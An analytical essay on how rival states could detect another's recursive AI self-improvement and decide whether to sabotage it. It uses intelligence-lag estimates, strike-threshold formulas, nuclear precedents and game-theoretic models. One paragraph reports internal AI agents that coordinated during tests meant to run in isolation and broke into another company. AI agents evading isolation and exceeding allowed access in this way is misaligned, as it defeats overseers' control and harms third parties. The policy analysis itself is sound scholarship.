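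Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, which the company attributed partly to better algorithms. Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. DeepSeek was not secretive about the model, which it let anyone download.

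The R1 case is only weak evidence that a country could miss a rival's recursive self-improvement. R1 came close to the best American models without passing them, so the surprise did the United States little harm. The surprise was also about a product's quality and price, so it doesn't directly show whether spies would notice a change in how a company does its research.

Arnold's additions don't close that gap either. Better algorithms show how good the research is, and chips show how much of it a developer can do, but neither shows whether a person or a machine decided what to try next. The professional activities of a developer's scientists, which the original proposal mentions in passing, are a more useful clue. If a laboratory's best researchers had little left to do while its models kept improving, a rival would have good reason to worry.

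Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption, common among strategists, that great powers will know how far their competitors have got and will recognize the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. It calls this problem "threshold observability" and lists it among the most obvious limits to comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

Chan and colleagues explain that the useful evidence stays inside the companies because developers use their newest systems internally first. As a result, substantial automation of research "could occur without external visibility". They suggest two kinds of indicator for the onset of an intelligence explosion. These are the extent of automation, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, and the pace of progress, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Existing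 reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report.

Some information gets out anyway. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that humans direct. Accidents can also reveal information. After an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, outsiders learned that roughly 1,200 of its internal agents had been coordinating with each other during cybersecurity tests they were supposed to complete in isolation, and had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Foreign governments thus learned something about how many agents OpenAI runs at once, but not who was directing its research.

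The best public indicator is probably Anthropic's scale, on which the share of fully autonomous research stood at zero in August. But Anthropic publishes it voluntarily. A company about to start a recursion, or a government that had taken over a company, could stop publishing. Rivals would notice, but they could not tell whether the reason was a recursion or a new policy on trade secrets.

Public statements are also hard to interpret because the incentives behind them can conflict. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on the company's acceleration, and that the report came out shortly before Anthropic was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position benefits if investors think its research is accelerating. A state that expects sabotage has the opposite incentive,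 and Arnold expects states to run disinformation campaigns that understate their progress. A foreign analyst would have to work out which incentive was stronger at the time.

China would probably detect an American recursion sooner than the United States would detect a Chinese one. Arnold describes security at American laboratories as "shockingly lax", and thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to the government and China is freer to conduct domestic surveillance. But leading Chinese companies release many of their models openly, and China has more laboratories to watch, since at least a dozen in America are developing frontier models.

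### Telling a recursion from ordinary research

Even a rival with a spy inside the laboratory would have to decide what counts as recursive self-improvement. Jackson takes up this problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first publication from a program on the subject at the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy nonprofit. Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model could be a programmer's assistant at one company and an unsupervised researcher at another. A rival that stole the model and tested it would learn what it could do, but not how its owner was using it.

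Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". In a passage quoted by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he describes two extremes of using AI to build AI. At one, companies use AI to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei wants a principled line between these extremes.

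A rival has to judge how far a developer has progressed towards an intelligence explosion, usually from evidence about a single step. The computer scientist Narayanan distinguishes six steps that people often conflate: delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. None of them guarantees the next. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people, and the benefits to their customers remain unclear. An intelligence report that AI writes all of a laboratory's code would therefore establish delegation and perhaps some automation, but not recursive self-improvement.

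Narayanan also expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, even after AI has taken over everything else. If he is right, a laboratory could look almost fully automated for years without becoming so. A government that warned of full automation early in that period would find it harder to persuade others later.

Rivals also have no agreed threshold to look for. Chan and colleagues call a precise, measurable definition of an intelligence explosion "tricky" and leave it to future work. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, expects a developer to exploit this by "salami slicing", or advancing in steps so small that none clearly crosses the line. Progress may be this gradual even if no developer intends it, because AI's contribution to research is likely to grow smoothly.

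### Why a visible speed-up comes late

A rival that can't see who is doing the research could watch for faster results, but the pace of progress is hard to measure while it is happening. Narayanan observes that productivity gains are obvious at once, while true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. Even METR, with a year of benchmark scores and privileged access, could estimate Anthropic's speed-up only within a wide range.

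Companies also use their models before they release them, so public evidence lags behind progress in the laboratory. Suppose the lag is four months in the earlier example, where a recursion doubles its pace after 10 months and would reach an asymptote after 20. Outsiders would first see the doubling in month 14, when the real pace is already 3.3 times what it was at the start and only six months remain. They would see a fivefold pace, which would be much harder to dismiss, in month 20, just as the asymptote arrives. They would not see a tenfold pace until month 22, two months too late. Minimum generation times would give outsiders longer, but the pace they saw would still be slower than the real one.

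An immediate jump in speed would produce a clearer signal, but outsiders would still see it late. In Forethought's median case, full automation immediately makes software progress about eight times as fast, which is about four times the usual pace of total AI progress. By the time the first public evidence appeared four months later, the developer would already have made as much progress as usually takes about 16 months.

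Watching results is therefore a poor substitute for a source inside the laboratory. It is still useful for confirming what a source reports, since leaders may be reluctant to act on one informant's word.

### Why leaders may hesitate

After a rival detects a recursion, its leaders still have to decide whether to sabotage it. Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons why a government might hold back. To risk a war, its leaders would have to be very confident both that superintelligence brings domination and that the other country is about to reach it. Many governments would not be confident about either, particularly if their own AI programs were not far behind.

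Leaders considering sabotage would also have to consider how the rival might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, especially since domination would still look uncertain and a war would result from their own decision.

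Legitimacy is another obstacle. Most governments regard training an AI model as normal commercial activity and firing missiles at a datacenter as an outrage. A state that attacked first would have to explain itself to allies and trading partners, probably while withholding its best evidence to protect the source.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also say that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, or military cyber units to prepare attacks on its datacenters, because that is already their job. The point about the agencies is convincing but limited. It suggests that a major power will have options ready, which shortens the time to act. But a head of government still has to choose one, and an agency's preparations don't make attacking a nuclear-armed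 country less frightening.

Norms could change, but mutual assured destruction took decades to become accepted doctrine, and recursive self-improvement may come much sooner. Laws might change norms faster than strategic arguments would. If the United States banned full recursive self-improvement at home, as Amodei proposes, China could cite that ban when objecting to an American recursion.

Some delays are avoidable. Chan and colleagues urge governments to run war games and to clarify in advance whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. A cabinet that has already debated its options can decide faster than one that still has to learn the basics. The new incident-reporting hotline between the United States and China, which Amodei welcomes, could help a government check a suspicion in hours. But asking over the hotline also reveals the suspicion to the developer,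 which may then act to protect itself.

### Six months from photographs to bombs

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop fully automated AI research, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programs. In March 2007, Israeli intelligence obtained photographs showing an almost finished nuclear reactor inside a building in eastern Syria. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor six months later, on September 6.

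Israel spent part of that time asking the United States to carry out the attack. American intelligence agencies had the same photographs as Israel and were confident that the building was a reactor. They were much less confident that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had not found a plant to extract the plutonium. President George W. Bush declined in July and proposed diplomacy instead. He later wrote that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies were prepared to say that the reactor was part of a weapons program.

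Detection took far longer than the decision. American officials later said that construction had begun as early as 2001, so most of T had passed before anyone had proof. The building was visible from space, but its builders had disguised its shape with thin outer walls and a false roof. A datacenter looks the same whatever its chips are doing, so it can hide a recursion without any disguise.

The six months are only a rough guide to how long rivals would take to act against an AI project. Israel had until the reactor started operating, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material, and it could use that time to gather evidence and consult. It could have acted sooner if necessary. The attack was also simpler than one on a major AI project would be. Syria had only one reactor and no nuclear weapons, and it chose not to retaliate.

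Governments can decide much faster when they have to. President John F. Kennedy learned on October 16, 1962, that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he announced a naval blockade six days later. He was acting against a nuclear-armed state, but he had photographs of unmistakable weapons. He also chose a blockade over an air strike, partly because the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. Leaders would have less certain evidence of a recursion, and if the process were software-only, they would have nothing to blockade.

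### How much delay sabotage buys

A successful attack may only postpone a decisive advantage, in which case its value depends on how long the delay lasts and whether the rival can attack again. The timing condition leaves this out because it covers only whether sabotage prevents the advantage.

Abecassis doubts that the delay would be long. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before training finished and could then go back to the last good copy. In the growth equation, the speed of progress depends only on how good the software is at the time, so a developer that returns to a copy from three weeks ago reaches every later stage three weeks late. If research is moving at ten times the old pace, the developer loses progress that would once have taken 30 weeks, but it can redo that work in three. It would probably need less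 time, since its AI researchers could keep their notes on what had worked.

Damage to equipment lasts longer but may not affect enough of it. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Abecassis says it likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. By Heinonen's figures for Iran, losing 11% of 9,000 centrifuges would have lengthened the time to produce material for one bomb from about 6.7 months to 7.5. An automated AI research project that lost 11% of its chips might slow down by a similar proportion, though it would lose more time if the developer shut everything down to look for further damage. Abecassis expects an AI project to be harder to sabotage, because its hardware may be of several kinds, in several places, and under different operators.

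Abecassis also reports on tabletop exercises, including one based on AI 2027, in which participants play the governments and companies involved in an AI race. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects. Both projects slowed down but continued. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls this "obviously a limited sample".

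These games are better evidence of how leaders would behave than of how well sabotage would work. They suggest that leaders would be willing to use covert attacks and would tolerate receiving them. But the damage an attack does in a game depends on the rules or on the person running it, and nobody has real data to base those rules on. If the organizers assume that sabotage only slows projects down, the game will show it only slowing projects down.

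Repeated sabotage could still matter. Suppose a rival can attack every eight weeks, and each attack sets the developer back three weeks. The developer then makes five weeks of progress in every eight, and a takeoff that would have lasted 12 months takes about 19. To stop the project altogether, each attack would have to set it back at least eight weeks, or the attacks would have to come every three weeks. A seven-month delay might be enough for the rival to catch up or for negotiations to start, but the developer will learn from each attack, so later ones are likely to delay it less.

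Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI is physically vulnerable. It requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacenters so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They also say that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI chips for "months or years". Both claims are plausible, but physical attacks and a blockade would work best together. A blockade alone does little to stop a recursion that improves software on chips the developer already has. Destroying those chips would stop or at least slow the recursion, and a blockade would prevent the developer from quickly replacing them. Wildeford and Delaney object that a developer could rebuild its datacenters or move its training elsewhere, but these objections are much weaker when attacks are combined with a blockade.

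Physical attacks, near the top of the escalation ladder, thus have the most lasting effect. Leaders would hesitate longest to order them, and under the original proposal they would ideally be unnecessary. A rival may have to choose between covert measures that it could approve quickly but that delay the project by weeks, and open ones that could delay it by a year or more but take much longer to approve.

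### A six-week pause that saves two or three days

Frontier AI development is rarely interrupted, but Anthropic recently delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to an announcement by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. No security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

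Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into their model and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which they think is slightly too low. On that estimate, about 95% of the delay disappears, because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its people and AI agents could keep finding better methods during the delay, and the next training run would benefit from them.

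The same model gives quite different results for a "waiting period", during which a developer may not use a new AI model for AI research. A 14-day wait for each new model throughout the takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Repeatedly interrupting the feedback loop delays a developer by at least roughly the length of the interruption, whereas interrupting one training run delays it very little.

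For a rival, this suggests that spoiling a single run would be a poor use of what might be its only chance, even if the attack worked perfectly. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the delay, so it could plan ahead and give its chips and staff other work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. A victim of sabotage can't choose the timing, may lose data or equipment in addition to time, and has to find out what happened before it can trust its systems again. An attack could interrupt experiments as well as training.

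Other differences make sabotage look less effective than the pause. Anthropic held back its next run for six weeks, while an attacker might get only a few days before the developer recovered. A government whose project was attacked might also respond with more money, more chips and fewer restrictions, which a voluntary pause would not provoke. The estimate of two to three days is best read as a warning against equating the length of a disruption with the length of the delay it causes, not as a forecast of what sabotage would achieve.

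### A range for the response lag

The ranges below are judgments, since nobody has measured any of these stages for AI. A prepared rival has a well-placed source or regular access to the laboratory, has agreed in advance what it would treat as a recursion, and has leaders who have already discussed their options. An unprepared rival relies on public evidence and starts planning once it is alarmed.

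| Stage | Prepared rival | Unprepared rival |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 to 12 weeks | 3 to 12 months |
| Decision | 1 to 4 weeks | 1 to 6 months |
| Action and first serious effect | 1 to 6 weeks | 2 to 12 months |
| Total (T) | 1 to 5 months | 6 months to 2.5 years |

For a prepared rival, the detection range draws on Heinonen's estimates for Iran, with the low end for open work and the high end for hidden work. Inspectors in Iran had legal access to the sites and knew what to measure, so the low end is optimistic for AI. The shortest decision time is close to Kennedy's, and the longest is close to Israel's. The times for action and effect have the least evidence.

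Adding up the best or worst case for every stage makes the range of totals somewhat too wide. Stages can also overlap, because a government can prepare an attack while its analysts are still debating whether one is needed. The totals cover only the time until the first serious effect, so a rival whose sabotage causes a three-week delay needs to have another measure ready before the three weeks are over.

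The earlier examples used lags of two and four months, which only a prepared rival could achieve. A rival's preparations also become less useful as its target improves security. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed its training run partly to improve the security of its model weights, and such work could cut off access that a foreign intelligence service had spent years acquiring.

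## Short windows and pressure to strike on ambiguous evidence

A government that suspects a rival of fully automating AI research will rarely be certain. It can sabotage the project immediately, or gather more evidence and risk acting too late. A fast takeoff would leave less time to respond and make waiting more dangerous, so a government that expects one has reason to act on weaker evidence.

### How sure a state needs to be

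A strike here means any act of sabotage, from a cyberattack to a missile. Let p be the probability that the suspected recursion is real, C the loss from striking, and H the harm if the rival wins. Let e be the chance that a strike works, and q the chance that it becomes too late to strike before one more round of intelligence shows whether the recursion is real.

Striking at once costs C for certain, plus H if the recursion is real and the strike fails. The expected cost is

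C + p(1 − e)H.

Waiting costs nothing if the project is innocent, because the new intelligence will show that and the state will leave it alone. If the recursion is real, the window closes with probability q and the state suffers H. Otherwise the state strikes after the wait, with the same cost and chance of success. The expected cost of waiting is

p[qH + (1 − q)(C + (1 − e)H)].

Striking now is therefore better when

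p > C/(qeH + (1 − q)C).

If q is zero, the threshold is 100%, since the state loses nothing by waiting until it is certain. If q is 1, the threshold is C/(eH), the lowest probability at which striking is better than never striking.

Suppose H is 100, strikes work 80% of the time, and another round of intelligence gathering takes a month. If the window's length has an exponential distribution with an average of m months, as in the earlier examples, q is 1 − exp(−1/m). The payoffs are illustrative, and the table varies the loss from striking.

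| Average window | Chance it closes within a month | Threshold if C = 2 | Threshold if C = 10 | Threshold if C = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 63% | 4% | 18% | 61% |
| 12 months | 8% | 24% | 64% | 93% |
| 60 months | 2% | 61% | 90% | 98% |

With a cost of 10, a state that expects a five-year window wants to be 90% sure before it strikes, while one that expects a one-month window strikes when it is 18% sure.

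Two governments with the same intelligence and interests could make opposite decisions because they believe different forecasts of takeoff speed. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND similarly argues that the actual rate of progress matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it.

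The downside of striking, C, matters about as much as the length of the window. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security, wants the United States to prepare for sabotage and even military strikes in case China is about to reach AGI first. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his view that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". If he is right, C is low for a cyberattack, and leaders could justify one on weak evidence. But covert sabotage may not achieve much. If a measure with C = 2 works only one time in five, the threshold is 15% with a one-month window and 58% with a twelve-month one, instead of 4% and 24%.

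Stokes has also urged American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Doing this before a crisis is sensible, but the answer will depend on an explicit or implicit forecast of takeoff speed.

The formula overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that another month of intelligence always settles the question. Suppose instead that the intelligence is inconclusive half the time, and that the state then strikes anyway. With a twelve-month window and a cost of 10, the threshold for striking falls from 64% to 47%. A state with poor sources gains less from waiting, so it should strike sooner, even though it is more likely to be wrong.

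The exponential distribution also implies that a state never learns how much of the window has passed. But in the earlier growth example, the time left fell from ten months to two as research accelerated. If a government's estimate of the average time left falls in the same way, its threshold drops from 60% to 27% during a single crisis.

### How often the target would be innocent

How often strikes hit innocent projects depends on how reliable the warnings are and how many suspicious projects are recursions. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 secretive AI projects are recursions, and that an intelligence agency receives a warning about 80% of the recursions and 10% of the innocent projects. It then has 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its warnings are correct.

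One warning is enough for a state to strike if it expects a one-month window and would lose 10 by striking. It would strike 135 projects, 70% of them innocent. A state that expects a longer window would wait for a second or third independent warning.

| Warnings needed | Chance the recursion is real | Average window at which a state would strike | Innocent projects struck, of 950 | Recursions missed, of 50 |
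|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 month | 95 | 10 |
| 2 | 77% | 12 months | About 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 96% | 60 months | About 1 | 24 |

The state that strikes on one warning is acting rationally given its payoffs. It accepts 95 unnecessary attacks because missing a recursion would be much worse. Better reasoning by its leaders would not prevent these attacks unless it changed their estimate of the window's length or the payoffs.

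The example depends heavily on the share of projects that are recursions. If only 10 in 1,000 are, a single warning is correct about 7% of the time, which is too low to justify a strike even with a one-month window. No intelligence agency can look up this share, because nobody has yet run a recursion. The warnings also may not be independent, since one informant's mistake could reach analysts through three different reports.

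In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes a plausible false alarm. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington carries out its sabotage plans, and China retaliates. Arnold also describes the opposite error, in which American spies miss a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first. Demanding more evidence before acting makes a false alarm less likely but a missed breakthrough more likely, as in the table.

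The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of months in which one could occur. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, argues that the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's abilities and intentions. She concludes that faster progress could be safer. Suppose each month brings a 1% chance of a false warning. A state that strikes on one warning has an 11% chance of attacking an innocent project within a year and a 45% chance within five years. If it needs two independent warnings in the same month, the five-year chance falls to 0.6%.

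A long wait for the recursion is much more dangerous if governments expect the recursion to be short. They could spend years watching ambiguous activity while believing they would have only weeks to respond if it turned out to be the recursion. Kreps's remedy would shorten the wait, but she assumes that rivals can follow each other's progress through published evaluations and the amount of computing power in use, neither of which would reveal much about a recursion inside a laboratory.

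### When each side expects the other to strike

Arnold fears a "preemptive spiral". Each state reasons that appearing close to superintelligence would lead its rival to attack, so it should attack first. Each knows the other is reasoning the same way. This can happen even if neither is running a recursion, because each is reacting to what it thinks the other believes.

The formula needs two more quantities to describe this. Let f be the chance that the rival strikes during the month of waiting, and A the harm a state could avoid by striking before the rival does. Waiting now costs an extra fA, so the threshold becomes approximately

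(C − fA)/(qeH + (1 − q)C).

With a twelve-month window, a C of 10 and an A of 30, the threshold is 64% if the state sees no chance of being struck. It falls to 45% if that chance is 10%, and to 26% if it is 20%. If the chance is one in three, the threshold is zero, and the state would attack without any evidence of a recursion. When one side's threshold falls, the other side has more reason to expect an attack, so its threshold falls too.

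How far the spiral goes depends on A, and there are reasons to think A is smaller than in a nuclear crisis. A nuclear first strike can destroy the weapons that would otherwise hit the attacker. Sabotaging a rival's AI project leaves its missiles and military hackers untouched, so the rival can still sabotage the attacker's project. A state that waits and loses a datacenter can likewise respond afterwards, so it has little to gain from going first unless the rival's project would be out of reach by then.

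Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes a first strike official policy. MAIM does ask states to strike first, but their ability to sabotage would often survive an attack, which gives them some of the same protection against surprise that submarines gave the superpowers.

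There are exceptions. A state that relies on its most advanced AI for cyberattack and defense might lose both capabilities if it lost its datacenters. A state with secret access to a rival's network may also feel that it must use that access soon, because the rival could close the gap at any time. The largest A would come from a threat to nuclear forces. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that a state that thinks a rival is close to neutralizing its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first".

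Short windows also encourage governments to approve strikes in advance. If a rival needs two months to respond, its leaders might save one month by approving a strike beforehand. That would raise the chance of responding in time from 14% to 37% if the window averages one month, but only from 97% to 98% if it averages 60 months. Governments facing short windows therefore have the most reason to approve strikes in advance, even though they would be acting on the weakest evidence.

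A standing order also makes the threat more credible, which should help deter a developer, but it may outlast the forecast that justified it. If officials wrote the order expecting a one-month window, it would still allow a strike at 18% after better research had lengthened the estimate to a year, unless someone revised it.

Arnold mentions in passing that sabotage plans might already be set to start automatically. Writers on military AI have a related fear of "flash wars", in which machines escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this fear and the risk that defense planners will rely on brittle AI recommendations whose reasoning they cannot inspect. The comparison is limited because autonomous weapons may have to react in seconds, while even a one-month window leaves time for officials to talk, so a government could speed up its decision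 a great deal and still have a person make it.

### Whether to join a rival's recursion

A state that suspects a rival of starting recursive self-improvement might start its own instead of attacking. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models this choice as a two-player game in which each player can start recursive self-improvement or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Starting brings that player a benefit of 1 but causes an expected damage of x, which both players suffer equally.

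If both players start a recursion and the risks add up, each gets 1 − 2x. If only one starts, it gets 1 − x and the other gets −x. If neither starts, both get zero. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which AI recursions either always end in catastrophe or never do. A second recursion then adds no risk, so each player gets 1 − x if both start.

| Damage, x | Do the risks add up? | Each player's payoff if both start | Payoff to a lone starter | Payoff to the one that holds back | Result |
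|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Both start and both benefit |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Both start, though both would prefer that neither did |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Neither starts |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Both start or neither does |

Conitzer's game is a prisoner's dilemma only at a middling level of danger, such as an x of 3/4 when the risks add up. At that level, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced, which is how people often describe the AI race. At an x of 3/2, racing does a player more harm than good even if the other side holds back.

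When the two players' risks aren't additive, a player that would never start alone may still start if it expects the other to. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a duplex whose builders may have used extremely flammable materials. If they did, one tenant's candles will burn down the whole house. A tenant living alone would not light any. But if the neighbor is lighting candles anyway, the tenant may as well enjoy some too, because they add no further risk.

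Conitzer finds it odd that both tenants would end up lighting candles, and suggests that habit might explain it. If they had always lit small, harmless candles, they might keep lighting candles even when only large ones were for sale. AI companies are similarly used to pushing ahead with less dangerous research.

The true situation is probably somewhere between the two extremes, as Conitzer says. Suppose that a second recursion adds half as much damage as the first. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if x is between two thirds and 1. If x is between 1 and 2, each player wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. If x is above 2, holding back is best whatever the other player does.

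Ambiguous evidence is most dangerous when players copy each other. With an x of 3/2 and risks that don't add up, a player that starts gets −1/2 whatever the other does. A player that holds back gets zero if the other also holds back and −3/2 if the other starts. So a player will start if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other has started. If x is 3, the chance has to be more than two in three. Convincing both sides that a recursion is very dangerous would therefore make each less likely to start one because of a false alarm.

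The game leaves out the fear that matters most to MAIM's advocates, which is that a rival will gain a monopoly. Conitzer sets the benefit of the other side's recursion at zero and notes that a different number would not change the argument. That is true if a player gains or loses the same amount from the other's recursion whether or not it starts one too. But a state might start a recursion to prevent a rival's monopoly. Suppose that a player loses an extra 1 if it holds back while the other starts. When x is 3/2 and the risks add up, a player loses 2.5 by holding back alone and 2 by joining in. A player that expects the other to start therefore does better by starting too, so suspicion can again lead both to start. A faster takeoff would make this extra loss larger.

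Sabotage gives the players a third option. If x is 3, the two projects' risks don't add together and the rival has started, joining in gives a player a payoff of −2. Sabotage that works 80% of the time gives it −0.6, minus any losses from the attack, including those from escalation. Attacking is then better than joining if those losses are less than 1.4 times what the player would gain from its own recursion.

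In the simplest model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Adding shared dangers, such as the misuse of AI or systems that act against their makers' intentions, can make cooperation possible. Conitzer and Root use different payoffs but agree that a large enough shared danger gives rivals a reason to hold back.

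### Is the race to blame?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think MAIM would encourage premature attacks. In a passage Mazarr quotes in his later essay, they argue that it will be very hard to tell when a rival's AI has reached the critical moment. Each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that attacks based on poor intelligence are a real danger, but they attribute this danger, like much of what critics fear from MAIM, to the race to superintelligence. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM's escalation ladder, red lines and talks to make premature attacks less likely.

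Some evidence supports the claim that the race creates the temptation to strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, say that expectations of an overwhelming and lasting advantage for the winner drive the race and make it dangerous. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in simulation games about AI, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The players did not need a doctrine to think of this option. Games are weak evidence about real governments, though, because the players don't face the consequences of a war.

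Mueller also points out that China might have no interest in attacking. It could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what they had learned, and try to apply the technology better. Mazarr adds that neither government now seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat. He thinks this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence.

This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja because a declared red line at recursion might look like such a threshold. A government that had thought of AI as a gradual economic competition would now have a particular event to fear. The temptation to strike may come from the race, but a doctrine can strengthen it by giving agencies a reason to prepare attacks and leaders a point at which to consider them.

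The window grows only if states draw the line earlier or developers respond to the threat by slowing down. Declaring a recursion unacceptable does not by itself change how quickly AI improves once the recursion begins, so q stays the same.

A declared line could lower the threshold for striking. A state that had given a clear warning would find it easier to justify an attack to its allies, and the victim might be less inclined to retaliate. If this reduced C from 10 to 5, the threshold with a twelve-month window would fall from 64% to about 45%. The lower threshold would make the threat more credible, but it would also make a false alarm more likely to end in an attack.

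The benefit comes from better evidence, because innocent developers who know what rivals are looking for can avoid looking suspicious. If this reduced false warnings from 10% of innocent projects to 2%, a single warning would be right 68% of the time instead of 30%. The 95 unnecessary strikes in the earlier example would fall to 19. But a developer that wanted to run a recursion would also know what to hide, which could reduce the number of correct warnings.

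If the threat works, warnings also become less trustworthy. Suppose that deterrence cuts the number of recursions from 50 in 1,000 projects to 10, while the warning system stays the same. The chance that a single warning is correct falls from 30% to 7%, and even two warnings make a recursion only 39% likely. Unless leaders became more skeptical of warnings as deterrence succeeded, a growing share of their strikes would hit innocent projects.

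Escalation ladders have a similar mix of effects. A mistaken small disruption does less damage than a mistaken missile strike, and the target's reaction may provide useful information. But because the damage is smaller, leaders will order a disruption on weaker evidence. At a cost of 2 and with a one-month window, the threshold for acting is only 4%, so a ladder may replace a few large mistakes with many small ones. The victim of a mistaken attack might also learn nothing from it, because it would not know which activity had caused the alarm. A very short window leaves no time for the early steps, so this safeguard would be missing when the pressure to strike was greatest.

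In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect both a race and a deterrence regime to raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and say they cannot determine which would raise it more. They still think deterrence deserves study because it might buy time for safety research and international agreements. Their assessment seems fairer than blaming either the race or the deterrent threat alone.

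### If only missiles still work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's strongest concern is that a large AI project may become safe from hackers and spies while missiles can still reach it. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". In their example, a state wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular datacenter, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat credible, the state might fire missiles at the building and risk a nuclear war.

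This would happen if even one worried country lacked the skill to use the milder methods, or if those methods did too little damage to stop a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a very large effect.

If governments lost their less harmful options, they would probably launch fewer mistaken attacks. With a twelve-month window, increasing the harm of a strike from 2 to 40 raises the threshold for striking from 24% to 93%. But each mistake would be far more serious, and the threat would be less credible. A developer might reasonably expect that no government would bomb a nuclear-armed country without being almost certain, and go ahead. Its rivals would then have to choose between a war and a possible defeat.

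Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. A developer will not expect an attack unless it knows that its rivals regard the project as a mortal threat. The two writers recall a saying from nuclear security that somebody always "doesn't get the word". A developer unaware of how its rivals see the project could cross the line without meaning to challenge anyone, and its rivals could take this as proof of hostile intent.

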